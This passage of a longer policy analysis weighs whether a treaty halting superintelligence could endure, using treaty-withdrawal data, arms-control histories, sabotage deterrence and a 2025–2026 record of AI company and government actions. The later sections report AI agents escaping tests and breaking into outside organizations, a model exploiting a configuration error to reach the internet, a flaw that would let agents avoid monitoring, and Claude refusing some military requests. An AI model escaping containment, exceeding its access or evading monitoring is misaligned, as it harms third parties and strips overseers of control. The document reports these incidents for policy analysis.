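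The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, adopted in 1969, sets default rules for leaving treaties that have no withdrawal clause. A party may leave if all the others consent. Otherwise it may leave only if the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies it, and then it must give 12 months' notice. In 1997 North Korea tried to leave a human rights treaty that had no withdrawal clause. The UN Secretary-General rejected the attempt, and North Korea later resumed sending the reports the treaty requires.

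The Vienna Convention also excuses a state when circumstances change fundamentally, but the test is hard to meet. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform what they still have to do. Finke (2026) suggests in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that an AI treaty might meet this test if a state outside it gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members. But negotiators who had already discussed that possibility could hardly claim that they had not foreseen it.

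A treaty can also expire, or a state can remain a member and secretly break the rules. For a halt on superintelligence, secret violations would be worse than an open withdrawal, because the other members would keep restraining themselves while the cheat moved ahead.

### How often states leave

Helfer counted 1,546 withdrawals between 1945 and 2004 across 5,416 multilateral treaties (those with at least three parties). States had joined such treaties about 32,000 times, so roughly one membership in 20 ended in withdrawal, a rate of well under 1% a year. All the withdrawals were from just 191 of the treaties, or 3.5%.

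*Principled and Pragmatic Exit*, a study of more than 4,800 withdrawals between 1919 and 2019, found that states leave security treaties less often than economic, labor or environmental ones. It also found that withdrawals peak at times of global transition, such as the end of the Cold War. A rapid advance in AI could be another such transition.

These rates are probably too low for a treaty on superintelligence, because most treaties do not require a state to give up something that might make it the most powerful country in the world. The counts also leave out secret violations, and Helfer's leaves out treaties between two states. Some withdrawals were temporary. For example, the United States left two UN agencies in the 1970s and 1980s to press for changes and later rejoined. But a state that left an AI treaty for a few years might build a superintelligence before it rejoined.

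Negotiators of security agreements often omit the withdrawal clause. *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) examined a random sample of 142 agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series and found that 60% had a withdrawal clause. Almost all the human rights agreements had one, but fewer than half of the security agreements did. Omitting the clause makes leaving harder to justify in law, but it does not stop a government that has decided to leave.

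Elections can bring in a leader who depends on different voters and interest groups from the last one, which is the usual reason for doubting a democracy's promises. *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (Leeds, Mattes and Vogel, 2009) tested whether states broke alliances before their scheduled end after a leader with a new base of support took office. Among alliances between two states from 1919 to 2001, such changes were associated with early exits in non-democracies, but the study found no effect in democracies. *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change* (Leeds and Mattes, 2022) extends the argument to foreign policy in general.

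The finding is encouraging about the United States and less so about China, where leadership changes are rare but might matter more. But it concerns alliances, in which states promise to help a friend, and an AI treaty would require them to accept limits alongside a rival. The alliance data also end in 2001, when a new American president announced that he would withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

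A treaty can last and still achieve little. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 224 statistical studies of treaties and combined the results of the 82 better ones. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only design feature that seemed likely to help treaties in other fields, including security. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* (Poirier and Hoffman) adds that oversight and transparency were not associated with success, and that treaties negotiated by larger groups of states tended to have smaller effects.

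This evidence is only loosely relevant to an American-Chinese agreement. The review excluded treaties between two countries, the kind the United States and Russia used to limit most of their nuclear weapons. It also relied on outcomes that researchers can count, which don't include the nuclear wars a treaty prevented.

### Agreements that ended or lost members

Six agreements on weapons have ended or lost important members since 2001. The last column gives the most likely main cause.

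| Agreement | In force | What happened | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | 1972–2002 | The United States withdrew | New government, acting on changed interests |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | 1988–2019 | The United States withdrew after Russian cheating | Changed interests on both sides |
| Open Skies Treaty | Since 2002 | The United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021 | New government |
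| Iran nuclear deal | From 2016 | The United States left in 2018 | New government |
| New START | 2011–2026 | It expired | Changed interests |
| Landmine ban | Since 1999 | Five European states gave notice in 2025 | Changed interests |

The ABM Treaty restricted defenses against long-range missiles, because a state with a good defense might be tempted to attack first. President George W. Bush wanted such a defense and gave six months' notice of withdrawal in December 2001. The change of president mattered, because his predecessor, Bill Clinton, had put off a decision on deploying one. But the Soviet Union, the other original party, had also ceased to exist, and Bush said the treaty kept the United States from protecting itself against terrorists and "rogue-state" missiles. Withdrawal from one treaty can also lead to the loss of others. Russia abandoned START II, another treaty on nuclear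 weapons, the day after the U.S. withdrawal took effect.

Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. In 2014 the Obama administration accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, but stayed in the treaty and tried to persuade Russia to comply. The Trump administration left in 2019. Officials in both countries had complained that China, which was not a party, was building large numbers of the missiles they had given up. Trump's election affected when the treaty ended, but Russia had lost interest in it years earlier.

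The Open Skies Treaty lets its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. In May 2020, Trump gave notice that the United States would withdraw, accusing Russia of restricting flights, and the withdrawal took effect 19 days after he lost that year's election. It outlasted his term because Joe Biden, who had criticized the decision, did not rejoin. Russia left too. Better satellites had made the flights less valuable to the United States, though not to allies without satellites of their own.

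The Iran nuclear deal is the clearest case of an agreement failing after a change of government. In 2015, Barack Obama and the leaders of five other powers agreed to lift sanctions on Iran in return for limits on its uranium enrichment. International inspectors were still reporting that Iran kept to the limits when Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018. He had no new reason to withdraw based on Iran's behavior or technology. Iran began to exceed the limits a year later, and by 2021 it was enriching some uranium close to weapons grade. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment sites.

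New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed up to 18 inspections a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). The treaty had a ten-year term and permitted one extension of up to five years, which Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin agreed to in 2021. Inspections had already stopped because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine. The treaty expired on schedule on 5 February 2026, leaving the two countries without an agreed limit on their nuclear arsenals for the first time in decades.

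Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention reports of a handshake deal between the United States and Russia to do nothing drastic for six months. But *Садитесь, тройка!*, in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, says that the two governments have no informal arrangement and are not negotiating. Putin had offered to keep the treaty's main limits for a time. The United States did not take up the offer because it did not want to restrict its arsenal while China enlarged its own. China replies that its arsenal is much smaller. Russia also wants any new talks to consider British and French weapons, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*.

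In September 2026 the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that US-Russia arms control talks should have begun "yesterday" and would take a long time (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). Trump said in October that he was willing to discuss the subject with Putin and Xi Jinping around a November summit in China. The delay is discouraging for AI because Washington and Moscow have negotiated about nuclear weapons since the 1960s and already know how to count missiles, while negotiators of an AI treaty would start without that experience.

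After Russia invaded Ukraine, the parliaments of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland voted by large majorities to leave the landmine ban. No change of government explains these withdrawals, which took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. All five countries border Russia, which never joined the treaty. Ukraine could not complete a withdrawal while at war, so it announced that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty does not provide for suspension.

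A powerful state outside the treaty contributed to three of the endings: China for the INF Treaty and New START, and Russia for the landmine ban. New technology was not the main cause of any of them. This gives little reason to expect an AI treaty to survive new technology, because missiles and mines changed slowly while these treaties were in force.

### Agreements that lasted, and one that never began

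The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, has about 190 members. Most of them renounced nuclear weapons in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise by the five recognized nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament. Only North Korea has withdrawn. It gave notice in 1993, changed its mind before the notice ran out, and left in 2003, though many governments dispute that it left lawfully. President John F. Kennedy had feared that as many as 25 states might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and nine have them today.

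The Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason so few states have nuclear weapons, because the United States also protects allies that might otherwise have built their own. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. The treaty also required little of the most powerful states, which kept their weapons, whereas a halt on superintelligence would require the most from the United States and China.

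The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its members have eliminated about 99% of them, and none has withdrawn. Members restricted trade in the chemicals with non-members, and rich members paid for poorer ones to switch. Manufacturers found substitutes, so compliance became cheaper. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned chemical were rising and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery.

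Two of these advantages would be weaker for AI. Illegal emissions show up in the atmosphere wherever they occur, but a secret training run leaves no comparable trace. Countries could also comply with the ozone rules more easily because substitutes were available, whereas better algorithms would make an AI treaty easier to break.

The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 and has 189 parties. Any of them could leave with three months' notice, and none has. But counting withdrawals overstates the treaty's success, because the Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons program for more than 15 years while it was a member. The Convention had no inspectors, and a state that cheats has no reason to announce that it is leaving.

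The Baruch Plan of 1946 failed before anyone signed it. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to a new United Nations commission, proposed that an international authority own or control every dangerous stage of nuclear work, from uranium mines to reactors. The authority would punish violators, and no great power could veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first and would not give up the veto. In December 1946, ten members of the commission voted for the plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

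Both sides had reasons for their position. The Americans would have lost their advantage before they could check Soviet compliance, and the Soviets would have had to stop their work and admit inspectors while the Americans still had bombs. Aschenbrenner's proposal to bargain from a clear American lead could fail in the same way, because the rival would have to trust an American offer to share that advantage later.

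### How long a halt would have to last

If an agreement has a 3% chance of breaking down each year, it has a 74% chance (0.97¹⁰) of surviving ten years and a 40% chance (0.97³⁰) of surviving 30. If instead each of two states independently has a 3% chance of leaving each year, the chance that both stay is about 94% (0.97²) for any given year and 54% (0.97²⁰) for ten years.

| Years needed | Chance of survival at 3% a year | Chance if either of two states may leave at 3% a year |
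|---|---|---|
| 5 | 86% | 74% |
| 10 | 74% | 54% |
| 20 | 54% | 30% |
| 30 | 40% | 16% |

The 3% is an assumption, but American experience makes it plausible. The United States spent about 97 years in total as a party to the ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty, Open Skies, the Iran deal and New START. Adding its years in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Montreal Protocol and the Biological Weapons Convention brings the total to about 244. Five endings in 244 years is about 2% a year, though this is only a rough estimate because eight well-known agreements are not a random sample.

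Nobody knows how long safety research would need. If it had a 10% chance of succeeding each year, it would take ten years on average. Under a treaty with a 3% chance of breaking down each year, it would succeed before the treaty ended about 77% of the time (10 divided by 13). If the research took 30 years on average, that would fall to about 53%. To have a 90% chance of lasting 30 years, a treaty would need a yearly risk of breakdown of about 0.35%.

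The real risk would vary from year to year. A rate of 3% a year amounts to about 11% in each four-year presidential term, and most of that might fall in the months after an election. The risk could also rise as algorithms improved. Even a halt that collapsed after 15 years would have given researchers that time, and the members might negotiate a new one. The value of the added time would depend partly on how quickly developers could catch up on the training runs they had missed.

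### Finke's plan for ending an AI agreement

People who want a halt usually expect it to end one day, so the agreement needs a way to end as well as a way for a dissatisfied party to leave. Finke reviewed several earlier agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer. None specified conditions that would show its purpose had been achieved. They mainly set out what a state should do to leave early.

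In Finke's scenario, the NATO countries and China cap the computing power that anyone may use to train a model, but some weaker states do not join. The cap rises in steps as members meet agreed conditions. Finke judges possible conditions by whether they correspond to the real danger, whether members can check them, whether they leave governments enough freedom, and whether they have worked in earlier treaties.

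Every condition for ending the ban has drawbacks. A fixed date is familiar and easy to check, but it would arrive whether or not researchers had solved any safety problems. Progress in safety research is more closely related to the danger, but governments may disagree about how much progress is enough. A period without AI accidents would be weak evidence that more advanced systems are safe, and someone who wanted the ban to continue could cause an accident on purpose. Waiting for a joint global AI project could let any state whose membership was required veto the end of the ban.

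Finke therefore recommends a five-year cap, starting immediately, while a new organization works out the conditions for raising it. If the members could not agree, they could extend the cap by two years or end it. Finke models this on the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed states to research before the Montreal Protocol imposed cuts, but puts the restrictions first because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thins.

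A single member could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. Finke imagines an outsider that has bought enough chips for a training run at the cap and is starting to build a data center for them. The fastest planned construction time for a very large frontier data center is 12 months, but one company finished a facility in about four. Members should be free to respond before the outsider is ready, so the notice period should be no longer than four months. This is shorter than most notice periods, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau studied.

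The short notice period protects members against an outsider but protects them less against each other. If the United States gave notice, China would have four months to change its mind or prepare to race. The MIRI draft would allow 12 months, but it would also require the departing government to give up its large chip clusters first. A government convinced that it was about to lose a race would be unlikely to do that.

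Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider could build frontier AI, partly because of the "relative success" of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size and number of warships. But that treaty let members leave with two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934, the limits ended in 1936, and the naval powers resumed their arms race.

A cap that lapses when members disagree is less likely to last than one that continues by default. Suppose each of two governments has an independent 80% chance of wanting to continue after five years. The cap then has a 64% chance of surviving if both must agree to continue it and a 96% chance if both must agree to end it, although either could still use the withdrawal clause. Governments may be less willing to sign a treaty that continues by default.

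### Making an agreement harder to leave

In the United States, a formal treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators who vote. Presidents often avoid this vote by making an executive agreement instead. Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* tracks 7,966 American agreements made between 1982 and 2012 and finds that treaties lasted longer than executive agreements. Nyarko attributes this to the Senate's consent being politically difficult to get, so that seeking it shows other countries that the government is serious. Another possibility is that presidents choose treaties for promises that both parties already support.

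The Senate's approval of a treaty does not stop a later president from leaving it. The Senate approved the ABM Treaty by 88 votes to 2 and the INF Treaty by 93 to 5, but Bush withdrew from the first and Trump from the second without asking the Senate. Congress had required Trump to inform it 120 days before giving notice that he would leave the Open Skies Treaty, and he did not wait. Since December 2023, a law has forbidden the president to leave NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. Congress could pass a similar law for an AI treaty, but no court has decided whether such a law is constitutional. Congress could also write the treaty's limits into ordinary law, which would still bind American companies after a president withdrew from the treaty.

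Negotiators can also choose a notice period that extends beyond the next election. The Paris Agreement on climate change allowed no country to leave in its first three years and then required a year's notice. Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave, but the withdrawal took effect only on 4 November 2020, the day after the election he lost. The United States rejoined under Biden 107 days later. When Trump returned to office, the three years had passed, so he had to give only a year's notice. An AI treaty with four years' notice would always give American voters a chance to reverse the decision, but a government that feared an outsider's progress would probably break such a rule.

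Verification helps more against cheating than against open withdrawal. The United States detected Russia's forbidden missile and still could not make Russia give it up. Inspections of the Iranian program did not keep Trump in the deal. But before a state gives notice, inspectors can warn the other members that it is preparing to leave, which matters if the notice period is only four months. Without verification, the United States and China would probably never sign an AI treaty.

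Shared gains give members a continuing reason to stay. This may be one reason trade treaties do well in Hoffman and colleagues' review, since each member profits every year and can lose market access if it breaks the rules. An AI treaty could offer its members chips, approved AI services and help with medical research. These benefits would need to stop when a state left and be hard to stockpile beforehand. They would still be small compared with what a leader might expect to gain from being the first to control a superintelligence.

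Penalties work best on states that depend on the others. The members of the Montreal Protocol could cut a country off from trade in refrigerants, and the Iran deal let other powers restore United Nations sanctions if Iran broke its promises. Neither penalty could have hurt the United States much. After it left the ABM Treaty, Open Skies and the Iran deal, its reputation suffered and it faced some hostile responses, but no sanctions that might have changed its decision. China is also so large that isolating it would be expensive for other countries. Both countries could place something valuable in neutral states in advance, such as the AI data centers that Scher and colleagues suggest locating abroad, so that other members could seize or destroy it if the owner withdrew.

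A fixed term with a review can make a long commitment easier to accept. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years, after which its members trusted it enough to extend it indefinitely. But a fixed term can also end when relations are too bad to negotiate a replacement, as New START's did.

### Threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Meta executive Alexandr Wang propose a form of restraint that does not require a treaty. They expect that if one state came close to dominating the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, and that this threat would deter any state from trying. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after mutual assured destruction, the idea that two nuclear powers will not attack each other because both would be destroyed.

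The sabotage would escalate in steps, starting with spies watching the project. Then hackers might secretly damage its training runs, and later attack its power supply or cooling more openly. Missile strikes on the data centers would be a last resort. The three want governments to make these steps clear in advance and to build large data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

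This approach has an advantage in durability. It needs no Senate vote, and a president cannot withdraw from it by giving notice. Each state would act from its own fear of domination, which is likely to survive an election. States could also use the threat to support a treaty, since a member that left would still have to consider what its rivals might do.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak in one respect, because a nuclear power threatens to respond to an attack that everyone would notice. A state that wanted to stop a superintelligence would have to strike first, based on intelligence reports about a computer program that might not be dangerous. If it had a 70% chance of detecting the project, a 70% chance of then deciding to act in time, and a 70% chance of stopping the project if it acted, it would succeed only about 34% of the time. The target could reduce its chance of being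 stopped by spreading the work over many sites or putting it underground.

Sabotage may also only delay a project. The Stuxnet computer worm, which the United States and Israel are widely believed to have made, damaged about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran replaced them. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, after which Saddam Hussein began a larger and more secret weapons program. Attacks on AI projects could also drive the work into hiding. Barnett and Scher expect mutual sabotage to carry a high risk of war, since a strike on a data center in a nuclear-armed country could lead to retaliation.

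The threat of attack would also depend on politics. A leader who thought the danger of superintelligence was exaggerated, or who feared war more, might decide not to attack. A rival that wanted to build superintelligence could wait for such a leader to take office.

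## What companies and governments have done about AI risk since 2025

Companies and governments can both be judged by whether they accepted setbacks for safety, such as lost sales or a delayed product, and whether they kept their commitments once doing so became inconvenient. The record since January 2025 is short and comes mostly from two companies and one American administration, so it is better evidence about them than about companies and governments in general.

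### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In it the company promised to pause development if a model was about to reach a specified level of dangerous ability before the safeguards for that level were ready. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI.

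Anthropic weakened its pause pledge in stages. At first it allowed itself to relax its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 it added the broader exception that Hastings-Woodhouse describes, for cases where a less careful competitor was overtaking it. In May 2025, the month it began to apply its current security standard, it decided that the standard did not have to stop sophisticated insiders. It dropped the pause pledge in a version of its policy that took effect on 24 February 2026.

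Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives competition as the main reason for the change. If one developer pauses while the others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. In a post about the change, Anthropic (2026) added that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

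Anthropic also said that no single company could provide some safeguards, such as security against theft by the most capable states. It had hoped that governments would act as the danger became clearer, but the US government had shifted its focus to competitiveness and growth.

The new policy still includes a promise to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate, or greatly speed up, the work of large teams of top researchers.

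- If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has the lead.
- If all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

Anthropic makes no such promise for a close race against a careless competitor, which is where a pause would cost it most.

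Williams and Freund disliked the change to Anthropic's policy at first but became more positive after studying it. They think a pause would have been a credible warning to the rest of the world, and that a report in which the company admits to an unacceptable risk but justifies releasing the model anyway would attract less attention. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer honesty about that to a promise the company would not keep. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because the admission would trigger burdensome duties.

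In exchange, Anthropic now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, including some it uses only internally. It has kept its existing safeguards. The reports need outside review only in narrow circumstances, so Anthropic mostly assesses its own models. It has also continued to rewrite the policy, and lists four further versions between April and July 2026.

Anthropic's pledge lasted two years and five months, and the company withdrew it before having to give anything up to keep it. That counts against relying on companies' promises. It also supports the case for government regulation, because the company that wrote the first such pledge concluded that it could not keep it alone. Anthropic's new policy recommends that independent bodies judge the safety arguments of every frontier developer. Williams and Freund point out that, by this reasoning, Anthropic should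 campaign harder for regulation than it does.

### How independent graders rate the companies' policies

SaferAI, an organization that assesses how AI companies manage risk, has graded the safety policies of 12 companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored each policy on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practices found among the 12 would score 54%.

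| Part of the policy | Median score | Score if a company copied the best practices of all 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The gap is widest in governance, where companies could copy older industries without waiting for new research. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audits of their risk management. None of the 12 promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. All scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, usually because they used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Several judged their risks relative to their competitors', which could allow the industry to lower its standards together.

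These grades measure only companies' written policies. A company might act carefully despite a vague policy, or ignore a detailed one. The scores also involve judgement, and one of the graders contributed to the model policy behind the criteria. Anthropic's 34% is for the policy it had before it removed the pledge to pause, not the current one.

### Training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI slowed down several times in 2026, and these decisions required sacrifices, unlike Anthropic's old pledge. In July, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from one of its tests and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had "critical" hacking abilities, the highest level in its safety policy. It began more testing and stopped any internal work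 on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

Eleven days later OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its frontier training and moved resources to safety (Heath 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, TIME). In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI gave the Hugging Face attack and the early results from Astra as reasons. It later said the pause had lasted two weeks and that it had delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. It began releasing Astra, with restrictions on hacking, on 3 September.

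OpenAI paused again on 20 September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. This time it stopped training all its most capable models. It then set teams of AI agents to try to escape from its research systems, and they found previously unknown flaws. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. By then OpenAI had repaired the flaws and barred internet access during training.

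METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that test AI systems, also reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to avoid monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards it relied on, but the two groups had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI had also told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents.

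In late September, OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits during internal tests. Some of Anthropic's models had broken into outside organizations during badly configured tests. The company said on 31 August that it had halted hacking tests by outside groups and paused its riskier kinds of training for several weeks.

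Both companies gave up time while their competitors continued, and OpenAI also gave up a product, but these sacrifices were modest. OpenAI's two training pauses totaled about 25 days, or 7% of a year, and the August pause covered only part of its training. OpenAI itself decided when to end each pause.

The two companies paused mainly over security and monitoring flaws, which staff can fix before resuming work. Nobody knows how long it would take to solve the alignment of superintelligence, so a pause to do that might last years. Neither company has shown that it would accept such a pause.

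### Amodei's essay and the replies to it

On 12 September, Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that called for outside evaluators, coordinated limits on training, and cooperation between governments worldwide. Anthropic promised to admit the evaluators regardless of what its competitors did.

Sam Altman agreed that developers should pace frontier AI development and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, however, implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown, and mentioned that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

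The firm commitments were about evaluators, who are a small burden to a company compared with a limit on training. Altman and Musk agreed in principle to the limit itself. Opinion inside Meta may also be changing. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote two months after Zuckerberg's remarks that AI researchers would have to depart from the "default path" to keep humans in control.

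### Washington goes from reporting duties to a voluntary accord

The US government dropped its safety rule for frontier AI before Anthropic dropped its pledge. In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required companies training the largest models to tell the government about the training and share their safety test results. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. The order lasted less than 15 months, about half as long as Anthropic's pledge, although it required much less of companies than a pause would.

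Trump's administration has since ruled out mandatory licensing, in Executive Order 14409. On 29 September 2026, after a summer of incidents, Trump hosted the heads of leading AI companies at the White House, and six companies signed an accord. Republic World's *After White House Meet With AI CEOs, Trump Taps Jay Clayton* calls it a voluntary agreement under which the industry would effectively police itself. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a dedicated board committee. The accord has no legal force, so a company that broke it would risk only embarrassment and the president's displeasure.

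Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. The group has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the government's role, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. That makes the report due around the start of February 2027. The group will review existing law and consider what Congress might do. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* notes that Trump has not said what powers the group will have.

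Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", because falling behind would expose the country to its adversaries. He expects AI rules to develop through discussion with the industry, as ways to measure financial risk did between banks and regulators. The task force also includes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, and Andrew Ferguson, who had criticized the companies' request for an antitrust exemption. The task force may still recommend binding rules, but so far the federal government has not slowed any American developer for safety reasons.

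### State and European laws

California has gone further than the federal government. Its law SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety policy that also covers models they use only internally. A company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own policy, though Stelling and colleagues point out that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The $10 billion that the hypothetical developer described earlier gained by skipping a year of safety work is 10,000 times the maximum fine for a violation.

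The law also gives companies a reason to promise less, because the state can fine them only for breaking promises they have made. Anthropic now has a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its legal duties, so it can change the more ambitious goals in its Responsible Scaling Policy with less legal risk. Still, a company can no longer quietly ignore the policy it has published under the law, as it could when all such policies were voluntary.

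New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. Both states could lose some of this power. Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court, and Congress could override those laws.

The European Union has the strongest powers over companies. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce this. The Commission can demand information, test a model, order a company to withdraw the model from the European market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual sales. A company with annual sales of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times California's maximum for a single violation.

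The EU also postponed another part of the Act before it cost companies much. Companies that supply "high-risk" AI, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to meet new requirements from August 2026. They now have until December 2027, and makers of regulated products containing AI have until August 2028, according to The National Law Review. These requirements concern discrimination and product safety more than loss of control, so the delay matters little for existential risk. But it shows that Europe will also postpone safety rules when companies complain about the burden.

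### What the Pentagon wanted from Anthropic

The longest dispute between a government and an AI company in 2026 was about limits the company wanted and the government did not. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic barred the military from using its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement.

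Anthropic argued that current models were too unreliable to select targets and that large-scale AI surveillance threatened privacy. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted AI contractors to accept "all lawful uses". The Pentagon also doubted that Claude would work when commanders needed it. PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) cites court records that describe Claude refusing some requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence. Anthropic's two conditions also applied to the special version it had built for national security work.

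Officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude on the government's terms, and also to declare the company a "supply chain risk". These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the military needed Claude and the second that it was better off without it. Anthropic refused to give way, and in February 2026 the government chose the second course. The Pentagon began removing Claude from its systems and barred contractors from using it in their work for the department.

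Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws to designate it a supply chain risk. One law defines such a risk narrowly, as the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled that the designation under this law was illegal because it punished Anthropic for criticizing the government's views on the use of AI.

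The other law covers "any person" able to deny, disrupt or manipulate the technology. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under that law by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions but thought the case turned on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought her colleagues had stretched the word "manipulate" beyond what Congress meant.

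Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal, and Lin's ruling remained in force. Federal agencies outside the military can still use Claude, and the company also supplies the Energy Department's Genesis Mission.

Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits for the Pentagon is the clearest example of a company accepting a cost for a principle. It could afford to, since each of its co-founders holds shares worth 100 times the value of the contract, though losing the business of defense contractors may cost more. The refusal may also have pleased its staff and other customers. It achieved little by the reasoning Anthropic used to drop its pause pledge in the same month, because the Pentagon could buy from a less scrupulous supplier. Anthropic refused anyway, so it sometimes keeps a commitment that its competitors won't match.

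The two uses that Anthropic refused could help someone seize power, because autonomous weapons can fight without the consent of soldiers and mass surveillance can find opponents before they organize. The Pentagon's demand doesn't show that it planned either use. Its officials wanted to decide for themselves how to use AI within the law, and many people would rather leave that decision to an elected government than to a company's managers. But the law changes slowly, and AI may make it practical to do things that legislators never thought to forbid.

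In a state project, no supplier could have set these conditions. Engineers could have objected, but they would have worked for the government that wanted the restrictions removed. The ruling also weakens the veto that Bostrom would give to companies, because the Pentagon may now exclude a supplier over openly stated restrictions. A developer that built in other safety limits could also be excluded. Exclusion at least leaves the company free to sell to other customers, whereas an order under the Defense Production Act would have forced it to supply the military.

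### The American-Chinese dialogue

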